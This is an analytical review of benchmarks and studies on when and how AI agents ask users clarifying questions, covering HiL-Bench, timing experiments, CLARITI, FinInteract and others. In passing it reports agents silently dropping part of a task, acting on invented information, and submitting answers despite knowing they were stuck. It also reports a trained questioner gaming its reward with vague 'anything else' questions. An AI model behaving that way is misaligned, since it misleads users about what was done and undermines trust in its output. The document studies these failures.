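A high Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee a correct result. An agent that asks four questions about the same task and resolves four of the five blockers scores 8 ÷ 9, or 89 percent, but will almost certainly fail because the fifth is unresolved. An agent that asks ten questions and resolves all five scores only 67 percent, even though it has all the information it needs. Most users would prefer the second agent. Ask-F1 also treats every question as equally burdensome, whatever is at stake in the task.

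### Results

Trinh and colleagues ran four models in the same harness, SWE-Agent, and scored them by pass@3. They averaged recall, precision and Ask-F1 over each group of tasks.

| Model | Full-information ceiling | With questions | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61% | 54% | 58% | 4.5 |
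| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59% | 36% | 45% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 23% | 54% | 32% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14% | 55% | 22% | 1.0 |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 35% | 26% | 30% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36% | 48% | 41% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 24% | 57% | 33% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27% | 52% | 36% | 1.8 |

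Every model lost more than half of its full-information score on the database tasks and nearly all of it on the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that gaps are harder to recognise in coding because models know so much about common engineering practice that they guess confidently. An undefined term in an unfamiliar company's database is easier to recognise as a gap.

### How each family of models failed

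A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by what had gone wrong. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs. In one task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to find mentorship badges, but it ignored the word "mentorship" without saying so and searched for any badge. In another, it used a column called economic_resilience to identify "stable economic conditions", although the documentation said that the column did not exist in the production database. The GPT models asked so few questions that having the ask_human tool hardly changed how they failed.

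Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the other models, but often never ran the decisive query. In announcing *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) emphasise that in 45 percent of Claude's "alignment failures", where an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That figure is weak evidence about asking because it comes from nine of 20 database runs in the baseline condition, where Claude had nobody to ask. The count when Claude could ask was eight of 20, which is more relevant, but the sample is still very small.

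Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions about databases, and many were too broad to get an answer. Access to a human did seem to make it more likely to act. Among its tool-use failures, the share in which it never made the necessary call fell from 56 to 18 percent, while the share in which it made a call with the wrong details rose from 38 to 82 percent. Trinh and colleagues conclude that access to a human leads Gemini to act, but mostly incorrectly. The counts are more favourable to Gemini because both kinds of failure became less common. Missing calls fell from 28 to three and wrong calls from 19 to 14, so wrong calls became a larger share of a much smaller total.

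Trinh and colleagues describe these patterns as signatures that persist across both kinds of task, but the way the models asked questions varied more. On the coding tasks, it was Claude that asked imprecisely, with about a quarter of its questions addressing a blocker, while Gemini asked fewer than half as many questions as it had on the database tasks and asked them more precisely.

### How much of the collapse comes from the scoring

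Trinh and colleagues conclude that judgment limits these agents, rather than raw capability. Their main evidence is the difference between agents' scores when they have full information and when they can ask questions. But an agent must resolve every blocker to pass, which alone would produce much of that difference.

Suppose a model resolves each of a task's four blockers with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and completes the work perfectly whenever it resolves all four. It succeeds in 0.6⁴, or 13 percent, of its attempts. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.13)³, or 34 percent, so the model fails about two thirds of the tasks even though it resolves most of the blockers.

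The same calculation with each model's actual recall, and the average number of blockers (four in the database tasks and 3.55 in the coding tasks), gives these predictions for pass@3:

| Model | Database: predicted | Database: actual | Coding: predicted | Coding: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 39% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% | 35% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
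| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

For Opus 4.6 and Gemini, incomplete recall is enough to explain the low scores on the database tasks. The calculated scores match the actual ones so closely partly by luck, because the calculation ignores mistakes made after the last answer and treats each attempt as a fresh chance, both of which make the calculated scores too high. Even so, an agent that gets about 2.4 of the four answers it needs per attempt could score 39 percent, and its judgment would be considerably better than the fall from 91 to 39 percent suggests.

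GPT-5.4 did far better on the database tasks than its recall would suggest, probably because its useful questions were concentrated in a few tasks. An agent that resolves two of four blockers in every task passes none of them, while one that resolves all four in half of the tasks and none in the rest could pass half, though both have a recall of 50 percent. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model that Trinh and colleagues tested later, resolved fewer blockers than Gemini 3.1 Pro but solved 21 percent of all the tasks, compared with Gemini's 20 percent. They attribute this to GLM's more efficient use of the answers, but it may also be because the blockers GLM resolved were concentrated in fewer tasks.

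### Judgment or capability

The full-information scores show that the models could usually finish database tasks once they had the facts. The evidence is weaker for coding, where three of the four models failed about a third of the tasks even with every answer supplied.

An agent that has to ask must first investigate well enough to find the gap and establish that no file fills it. Giving the agent full information removes this work as well as the decision to ask. The check without database access shows how much recall depends on the investigation. A model that reads code and documentation better should therefore find more blockers, even if it is no more willing to ask. What Trinh and colleagues call judgment includes some of this reading ability.

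Elfeki and colleagues call the gap "a training problem, not a capability problem". They cite an experiment in which training raised a smaller model's Ask-F1 by 28 points on databases and 17 on coding. Software also matters. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that instructions that raised Codex from 7 to 53 percent raised Claude Code only from 3 to 15 percent.

Newer models have made the claim that no model comes close to its full-information performance out of date. On Scale AI's leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7 percent over both kinds of task, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.0. With full information, the four original models averaged between 77 and 87 percent across the two domains. The leaders now do about as well when they have to ask for missing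 information, though they would presumably score higher if they were given it.

The rise from the 24 percent that Opus 4.6 scored in the paper looks very large partly because the all-or-nothing rule exaggerates improvements as well as failures. In the four-blocker example, raising the chance of resolving each blocker from 60 to 80 percent raises pass@3 from 34 to 79 percent. The leaderboard's scores for some older models have also changed without explanation. Opus 4.6 has gone from 24 to 38.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 20 to 35.3, so part of the apparent progress since the paper may come from changes in testing.

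The new scores also don't show whether the improvement came from better judgment or greater capability. The newer models are better at most things, and developers may have trained them to ask clarifying questions. Two thirds of the HiL-Bench tasks are public, so developers may have trained some models on them. Two newer models also scored lower than earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3 percent, compared with 39.7 for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3, compared with 41.7 for Opus 4.7. Each score has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so neither drop is certain.

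### Answers that are worth nothing alone

When a task has several blockers, the average gain per question can be misleading. For example, an agent might succeed 90 percent of the time with all four answers and never with fewer. Its average gain is 22.5 percentage points per question, but the first three answers add nothing and the fourth adds 90 points, whatever order they come in. If the agent stops after three questions, it spares its user a quarter of the effort but gets none of the benefit. An agent that values its questions one at a time, as most of the decision-theoretic methods do, may never ask any because the first answer alone adds nothing.

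An agent with moderate recall therefore wastes much of its user's help. If resolving one blocker did not affect Opus 4.6's chance of resolving another, it would have gotten all four answers in only 14 percent of its attempts at the database tasks, and those attempts would account for less than a quarter of the answers it received. The rest would have gone to attempts that still lacked at least one fact.

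Its gain per question was correspondingly low. It asked about 4.5 questions per attempt, or 13.5 over three attempts, and gained at most 39 points, which is about 3 points per question. On the same scale, its predecessor Opus 4.5 gained 15 points per question on LHAW's MCP-Atlas variants. The tasks and the tools for asking differ. LHAW also removes only one or two facts from each task, so a single good answer is much more likely to supply everything that is missing.

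Partial answers are usually worth more in ordinary work than in HiL-Bench, which gives them no credit. If a sales report covers the right months but uses the wrong currency, the manager can ask for a correction and is still better off than with a report that gets both wrong. HiL-Bench's scoring suits tasks in which one wrong detail makes the whole result useless, such as a bank transfer with the right amount but the wrong account number.

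## Experiments that control what is asked, when and how often

An agent may gain little from asking because the missing information isn't very useful or because it asks poor questions or asks them late. Researchers can separate these explanations by making some of the agent's choices for it. If they supply the missing fact themselves, the change in success shows how much that fact helps the agent, regardless of its skill at asking. If they fix the number of questions, an agent can no longer gain an advantage by asking more of them.

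Requiring an agent to ask questions does not always improve its results. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user reworded 74 web tasks as different people might, such as a retiree or a manager with a deadline. GPT-6 Astra met 67.5 percent of a task's requirements on average with the original instructions and 43.4 percent with the reworded ones. When the researchers made it ask at least one question before acting, it met 42.1 percent. Its questions may not have been about the missing information. In the main experiment, only 24 percent of the 609 questions that nine models asked were about something the user had left out. Most of the losses, however, occurred because the agents acted on what the user had said but got part of it wrong.

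Forcing an agent to ask a question can even do harm. When GPT-6 Astra had the original instructions, a forced question lowered its success on tasks such as ordering food from 58 to 47 percent (four tasks out of 36), because the simulated user replied with constraints that the instructions did not contain.

### Supplying the answer early or late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers gave agents 84 incomplete tasks, which Pu and colleagues had built for LHAW, and supplied the missing fact at set points during a task. The fact concerned the goal (such as the output format), the input (where to find the data), a constraint (such as a date range) or the context. It arrived in a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents had no tool for asking questions.

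To decide when to send the message, the researchers counted how many actions each model took on average when it had the complete instructions. If the average was 12, the 50 percent message arrived around the sixth action. They tested messages at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, along with a no-question baseline and a full-information ceiling, in more than 6,000 runs with four models. The MCP-Atlas tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a message at 10 percent arrived after the first or second action, almost as early as a question asked before starting. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) places interruptions in web-navigation runs in a similar way to test how agents handle changed instructions.

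The researchers expected an answer to lose value as the agent built on a wrong assumption. Their model sets an upper limit:

*value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))*

The commitment, *C*(*t*), is the share of the agent's work that depends on the missing fact. Suppose knowing the output format from the start would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points. Once three quarters of the work depends on the format, learning it can add at most 10 points. The goal affects nearly every action, so under the model, information about it should lose value quickly. Information about the input data should lose value more slowly, because only some steps use the data. An agent that learns of a constraint late may have to repair work that violates it.

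Taken literally, the formula is too strict. It counts only the actions taken so far, so if an agent's first action depended on the goal, its commitment would be 100 percent and an answer would have no value under the formula. It would be more sensible to measure commitment as a share of the whole task. The formula also assumes that an agent can't undo its work, but an agent can often delete a file and start again.

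These are the main results, scored by pass@3. A case is one model working on one task variant.

| Missing information | Cases | Full information | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 18 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input | 28 | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Constraint | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
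| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 21 | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input | 24 | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint | 31 | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 65 | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Input | 50 | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

On MCP-Atlas, the results for goal information fit the prediction well. An answer given 10 percent of the way through the task brought nearly the full benefit, one at 30 percent brought a quarter of it, and one at 70 percent brought none. Input information still helped a little at the halfway point.

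On SWE-Bench Pro, however, goal information kept most of its value even at 70 percent. How long an answer stays useful therefore depends on the task at least as much as on the type of information. Gulati and colleagues suggest that MCP-Atlas tasks usually have one correct approach, so a wrong start wastes most of a short run. A coding agent may change direction more easily because it can rewrite a function without restarting the task. The SWE-Bench Pro curve is also flatter than it should be, because some tasks took only one action with complete instructions, and in those tasks all five messages arrived at the same point.

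The samples are small. On MCP-Atlas, the drop from 78 to 50 percent for goals is five cases out of 18, and the benefit of input information at the halfway point is about one case out of 28. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints, only up to 30 percent of the way through the run, and only in tasks where agents always failed without the fact.

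The paper's abstract overstates these results by claiming that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. On MCP-Atlas, agents that received input information at the 90 percent point did do worse, but only by about two cases. On SWE-Bench Pro, success was 12 to 35 points above the baseline after late answers about goals, inputs and constraints.

The researchers also argue that the effects of timing come mainly from the tasks, because rank correlations between models were high on TheAgentCompany (0.78 to 0.87). But these correlations compare which tasks the models solved, so they would be high if the same tasks were hard for all the models, even if timing made no difference. Timing made very little difference on TheAgentCompany.

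A late answer can waste work without affecting success. On TheAgentCompany, agents took some actions before the message that were absent from the full-information runs. The share of such actions rose from 0 percent for the earliest messages to 22 percent for the latest. This is an upper limit on the waste, because an agent can learn something useful from these actions, such as which table holds the customer records.

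### Why a late answer may not undo a wrong start

A model can keep a wrong assumption after it is corrected, even when it has no earlier actions to undo. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models the same information in different orders, in short writing, planning and coding tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 50 percent of the time when the clarification came before the ambiguous request and 43 percent when it came after. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 55 to 46 percent. The models often acknowledged the correction but kept parts of the earlier interpretation in their final answer.

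In a small follow-up test, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request, and its success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent. This suggests that some of the value lost when answers come late can be recovered, though the researchers caution that recency and other effects of word order may explain part of their results. Leftovers from the earlier interpretation were most common in coding, which seems at odds with the finding that late answers remain valuable on SWE-Bench Pro. An agent that works in a real codebase may have more chances to notice that its first approach no longer fits.

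### When agents choose the moment themselves

Gulati and colleagues compared their curves with 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which three models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers describe this as natural behaviour, but they told the models in the prompt to ask, as in LHAW.

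The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time, but the strongest evidence for the curves behind that conclusion comes from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, agents that learned the goal 10 percent of the way through a run succeeded no more often than agents that never learned it, so asking earlier would probably not have helped. The researchers also call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", although every task had something missing and it asked in only about half of its sessions.

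Some questions may also come late because the agent reasonably searched for the answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models when an agent should stop searching and ask. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the company's records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the records are less likely to contain the answer, so the second search has a 21 percent chance and the third 14 percent. After enough failed searches, asking becomes the better option.

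This point can come sooner if the agent has other work to do while it waits for the user's answer. For example, an agent preparing a sales report could ask about the currency and then collect the figures. The timing study doesn't measure this advantage, because its forced messages arrive without any wait.

### Which information is worth asking for

The coding study *Asking What Matters* controls the content of the missing information instead of its timing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) divided the information in bug reports into six types, such as error messages, version numbers and descriptions of the expected behaviour. GPT-5 then wrote three incomplete versions of each of 500 reports, each leaving out a different random selection of types.

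To work out how much each type contributes to success, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The Shapley value of a type is the average amount it adds to success over every possible order of supplying the types:

*φᵢ = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

Here *S* is the information the agent already has when it receives type *i*, and *v* is its success rate.

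For example, suppose an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time with neither an error message nor a version number, 40 percent with only the error message, 25 percent with only the version number, and 50 percent with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5 points. The version number adds 5 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to the full improvement of 30 points.

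The researchers trained three statistical models to predict the agent's success from the types of information present, instead of running the agent with every combination. They then used Shapley values to divide credit for the predictions among the types. Error information received 34 percent of the credit, implementation details 18 percent, version and environment 16 percent, steps to reproduce the problem 14 percent, expected behaviour 11 percent and external references 7 percent.

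These shares are rough estimates. The statistical models were right more than 80 percent of the time, against the paper's baseline of 52 percent for always predicting the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76 percent of the incomplete reports, so always predicting failure would have been right about that often. The shares also come from absolute values, so a type's share includes its effect on the prediction in either direction.

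The paper argues that the information people most often leave out is not the most valuable, but its figures conflict. In its table of 112 vague reports, 65 percent lack error information and 33 percent lack the expected behaviour, while its discussion swaps the two numbers. If the table is correct, the argument fails, because error information is both the most valuable type and the one most often missing.

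### Questions the user can answer

A question about valuable information is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable if the full report contains the answer and the incomplete version doesn't. A user can share an error message or say which version of Python they use, but probably can't explain what order a program's internal components run in. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see, copy or produce with a simple command.

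The researchers used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions. It asks them all before the work starts, and a separate model then fixes the bug. They began with Qwen3 8B, showed it 3,000 examples of good questions, and continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from their scores. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, scored each set of questions in four stages:

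1. Does the incomplete report already contain the answers?
2. Are the questions specific to this report and different from one another?
3. Does the full report contain the answers?
4. Do the questions concern the types of information with the highest Shapley values?

A set of questions that fails one stage gets no credit for later ones. Without the first stage, the model could earn points for answerability by asking for information already in the report. Rewarding actual bug fixes would have been more direct, but it would have required a complete run of the coding agent for each set of questions.

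On 250 incomplete reports from projects that were not in the training data, CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41 percent fewer questions:

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Gain (points) | Questions per report | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | | | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 7.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 13.2 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 14.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | | | |

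CLARITI fixed three more bugs than GPT-5, effectively a tie, but gained nearly twice as much per question. About 26 percent of its questions concerned errors, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's. Only 37 percent of each model's questions were answerable, so CLARITI needed roughly one useful answer per report and GPT-5 roughly two.

It is less clear which part of the training made the difference. Without the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4 percent, and without the reward for valuable information it fell to 32.0 percent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues infer that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent. But both versions averaged roughly 0.85 answerable questions per report, so the number of answers can't explain why one did better. With 250 reports, much of the difference between them could be due to chance.

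The test also favors CLARITI in two ways. First, the simulated user can answer only from the full report, and CLARITI's training rewarded questions under the same rule, whereas a real user could run the program again and report what happened. Second, GPT-5's prompt asked for "a limited number" of questions without saying how many, so GPT-5 might have done just as well with three if the prompt had set that limit.

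### One, two or three questions

A fairer comparison gives every model the same number of questions. Huang, Xu and colleagues did this in *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), using 518 search requests based on real queries to Baidu, the Chinese search engine. They made each request vague by removing details such as dates, places or criteria, then had seven models write exactly one, two or three questions about it.

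A simulated user answered questions using the complete request, or replied "unknown" if the request didn't contain the answer. Another model rewrote the vague request using only these replies, and a search agent called WebDancer then researched the rewritten version. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of facts in a reference answer to the complete request that the agent recovered, with more weight for important facts and half credit for facts it partly recovered. Without questions, the average score was 19.4.

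| Model | Gain with one question | With two | With three | No useful answer to any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 41% |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 4.0 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 42% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.1 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 42% |

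The average gain was 4.9 points with one question, 7.0 with two and 7.4 with three, so the third question added only about half a point. ERNIE, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, which had gained least from the first question, gained about 3 more points each from the second, while GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini gained 1 point or less. These three seem to have been better at asking the most useful question first.

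The ranking changed with the number of questions. GPT-5.2 came first with one or two questions but sixth with three, when ERNIE came first. Comparing models at only one number of questions could therefore favour models that choose a single question well or models that choose a set well.

The ranking with three questions is uncertain, though. The gains with one question have margins of error of about 1.5 points, and with three questions, six of the seven models are within a point of one another. ERNIE also simulated the user, rewrote the requests and graded the results, and several of the researchers work at Baidu, which owns ERNIE. When GPT and Claude models did the grading instead, GPT-5.2's gain with one question shrank from 7.0 points to between 2 and 2.5, although it was still larger than ERNIE's. The researchers did not repeat this check with three questions, where ERNIE leads.

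More useful answers did not reliably bring higher scores. With three questions, GPT-5.2 received about 1.25 useful answers per request and ERNIE 0.85, yet ERNIE's score rose more. Perhaps the answers ERNIE received were more relevant, or the other components worked better with its questions. Some of the gain may also come from rewriting the request, because every request with questions went through a rewriting step, while the baseline used the vague request as written. Huang and colleagues did not test rewriting alone.

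Many questions sounded sensible but yielded no information. Gemini asked about the user's region in half of its single questions, and the simulated user could not answer 87 percent of those that asked only about region. A real user could usually say where they live, so the test probably underestimates the value of these questions. The test also rules out follow-up questions, because the models write all their questions at once.

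The best number of questions can be much higher in other tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) varied the maximum number of questions an agent could ask in simulated airline and retail tasks. Success did not improve when the maximum rose from zero to two, but it kept rising as the maximum went from six to 16, then levelled off or fell. Overall, the success rate rose from about 15 to over 21 percent, possibly because tasks such as changing a flight need several details at once.

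## Comparisons between weaker and stronger models

A stronger agent makes better use of an answer but needs fewer answers, so whether it gains more from asking is an empirical question. Researchers can measure the gain by comparing models on the same tasks with and without clarifying questions. However, a stronger model usually asks different questions, so a larger gain could come from those questions or from better use of the answers.

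*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trained one small model to ask questions and attached it to five agents of different ability. This nearly separates skill at asking questions from skill at the task.

### One questioner for five agents

The agents handle simulated customer-service requests, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. After an agent uses a tool, the questioner, called the clarifier, reads the history and either stays silent or asks the simulated customer one question. The agents can also talk to the customer themselves, so the experiment measures what the clarifier's questions add.

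During training, each question earned a reward:

*R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] ÷ L*

Here *G* is a written description of what the customer really wants, *L* is its length in tokens, *x* is the history, *Q* is the question, *A* is the answer, and *P* is the probability the clarifier itself assigns to *G*. Asking nothing scores zero, so a question scores above zero only if the answer raises this probability.

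In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking whether the customer still wants the exchange earned a reward of −0.05. Asking how the customer would like to pay earned 0.65, meaning that each token of the description became nearly twice as likely on average. A reward for information can encourage irrelevant questions, but this is less likely here because the researchers removed details such as the customer's personality, leaving little in the descriptions besides what the agent must do.

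In early trials, the clarifier learned to ask whether there was anything else, because the cooperative customer responded by revealing the next part of the goal. The researchers therefore trained it with a stricter customer who gave nothing away in reply to vague questions. The training used only retail tasks, and the test used 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. These results average the two groups:

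| Agent | Success without the clarifier | Gain (points) | Questions per task | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 6.4 | 0.7 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 4.3 | 0.5 | 8.6 |

The two DeepSeek models succeeded most often on their own and also gained the most. The researchers report a clear positive correlation between ability and gain, and the figures above give a coefficient of 0.88. The difference per question is much larger, because the clarifier asked fewer questions when it worked with the DeepSeek agents. (The paper's headline gain of 3.7 points is slightly too high, since the five gains average 3.4.)

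The comparison covers only five agents, though, and each gained only a few tasks. Out of 165 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved about seven more with the clarifier, DeepSeek-R1 six more, and the other three between two and four more. Six of V3.2's seven additional tasks were airline tasks. No agent solved more than three additional retail tasks.

The pattern could also arise if the DeepSeek models simply made fewer mistakes in the rest of the task, without understanding the answers any better than the others did. Each agent's gain was between 10 and 19 percent of its own starting score, with no trend from weak to strong. By the earlier formula, if two agents guess the customer's intention equally well but one is twice as reliable in the rest of the task, the more reliable agent has twice the starting score and gains twice as much.

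Qwen3-8B also had little to gain. When the customer stated everything at the start, it succeeded in 18.0 percent of tasks, only 2.6 points above its baseline, and the clarifier recovered 2.4 of those points. The 18.0 percent isn't a strict ceiling, because the same agent succeeded in 21 percent of tasks in the experiment that allowed more questions. The researchers give a ceiling only for Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear whether the stronger agents recovered a larger share of what they had lost.

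The clarifier's questions also varied more between agents than the design suggests, because it reacts to what the agent has just done and different agents make different mistakes. An untrained Qwen3-8B in the same role lowered the success of four of the five agents by 1.5 to 3.5 points but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's by 6.3. Perhaps V3.2 is good at ignoring poor questions, but DeepSeek-R1, which had started slightly higher than V3.2, lost 1.7 points.

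In the reverse test, with one agent and several questioners, larger models generally asked more useful questions, but a small trained model helped nearly as much as the largest. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, untrained questioners with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters changed its success by −3.5, +0.9 and +2.0 points, and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, raised it by 2.7. The trained clarifier, with only 1.7 billion parameters, raised success by 2.4 points while asking a third as many questions as DeepSeek-V3.1. Before training, it had lowered success by 0.5 points.

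### Financial questions with two defensible answers

For every question in FinInteract, Wang and colleagues recorded two answers, one for the reading the user intends and one for a default reading that a non-expert might assume. A grader can therefore tell whether an agent gave the intended answer, the default one, or neither. In the earlier example of Meta's operating income, the intended answer covers the whole company and the default covers only its Family of Apps segment. Five annotators who saw only the questions and the source passages chose the default reading 66 percent of the time, but the label "default" looks doubtful in the Meta example, since most people who ask about a company probably mean all of it.

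Agents answered the test's 173 questions with a search tool that returned a passage containing both figures, and then again with the option of asking a simulated user yes-or-no questions. GPT-5's score rose from 6.4 to 20.2 percent, while GPT-4o's fell by 7.5 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that interaction "helps the strong model and harms the weak one".

They tested 14 other models as well. This table lists all 16 by their score without questions:

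| Model | Search only | With questions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (pilot) | 6.0% | 30.0% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.1% | 12.1% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 4.6% | −7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 24.9% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.5% | 22.5% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.2% | 8.4% | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (pilot) | 28.0% | 24.0% | −4.0 |
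| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.3% | 11.6% | −16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35.8% | 28.9% | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.6 (pilot) | 36.0% | 30.0% | −6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (pilot) | 38.0% | 34.0% | −4.0 |
| Grok 4.5 (pilot) | 40.0% | 32.0% | −8.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (pilot) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (pilot) | 46.0% | 44.0% | −2.0 |

The full table doesn't support the conclusion. Eleven of the 16 models gained nothing or lost accuracy. All five that gained had scored below 20 percent with search alone, and none of the nine that had scored above 25 percent did. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because a model that scored high by luck without questions will tend to score lower with them. But nothing in the table suggests that stronger models gain more.

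The pilot models answered only 50 questions each, so their losses of 2 to 8 points represent one to four questions. Among them, only Gemini's gain of 24 points is clearly larger than chance variation. The pilot scores can't be compared directly with the others, because GPT-5 scored 34 percent on a set of 50 questions and 20.2 percent on the full test.

GPT-5's gain is partly due to its oddly low score with search alone. In that condition, it scored lower than Qwen3-4B, the smallest model tested, and gave neither recorded answer 83 percent of the time. GPT-5 also wrote the test questions, and Wang and colleagues discarded those that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini could answer without knowing the intended reading. They acknowledge that this filter lowers the GPT-5 family's scores when the models answer from memory. It may also have lowered GPT-5's search score, which would make the gain from asking look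 larger.

The four Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B make a fairer comparison, because they come from the same developer and share a design. Their gains were 4.0, 10.5, 4.0 and −18.8 points. The gains peak at a middle level of capability, as predicted, but the peak is hard to attribute to clarifying questions alone. Qwen3-8B asked a question on only 15 percent of the test, or about 26 items, yet its score rose by the equivalent of about 18 items. For its questions to explain the whole rise, nearly 70 percent of the items it asked about would have had to change from wrong to right. The different prompt in the second condition probably accounts for some of the improvement.

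Qwen3-32B asked clarifying questions on about 61 percent of the items, and its questions were better targeted. When the ambiguity concerned which part of a company the user meant, the 32B model made that the main point of its question 68 percent of the time, while the 4B and 14B models never did. It still lost more accuracy than any other model.

Some models lost accuracy because they stopped giving answers. After the simulated user replied, GPT-4o often asked for the period or definition again instead of stating a figure, and these refusals made up 87 percent of its errors. Its share of default answers fell from 37.0 to 6.4 percent, so asking hadn't steered it towards the wrong reading. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave no final answer in 76 percent of its Chinese conversations.

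When Wang and colleagues gave five models the intended reading, all of them scored between 90.2 and 95.4 percent, so they could read the accounts about equally well. GPT-5-mini, which had scored zero with questions, was among the best. The differences between these models' scores with questions must therefore come from how well they found out what the user meant and then committed to an answer. People found this hard too, at least in this format. Two annotators with financial training, who could ask one yes-or-no question per item, scored only 30 percent on 50 items.

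### Progress in search and progress in asking

FinInteract gave models a passage containing the answer, whereas *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that had to find answers on the web. Each of its 210 questions fits both an obscure answer and a popular one. One question describes a team sport in which players hit a fast projectile and their opponents try to intercept it. The popular answer is baseball, but the correct one is Hornussen, a Swiss game. An agent can find this out by asking a simulated user yes-or-no questions, such as whether the projectile is a puck.

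Over 15 months of model releases, scores on BrowseComp, a search test with complete questions, rose from about 10 to 70 percent, but scores on InteractComp stayed between roughly 6 and 14 percent. Deng and colleagues conclude that developers have neglected interaction while search has improved.

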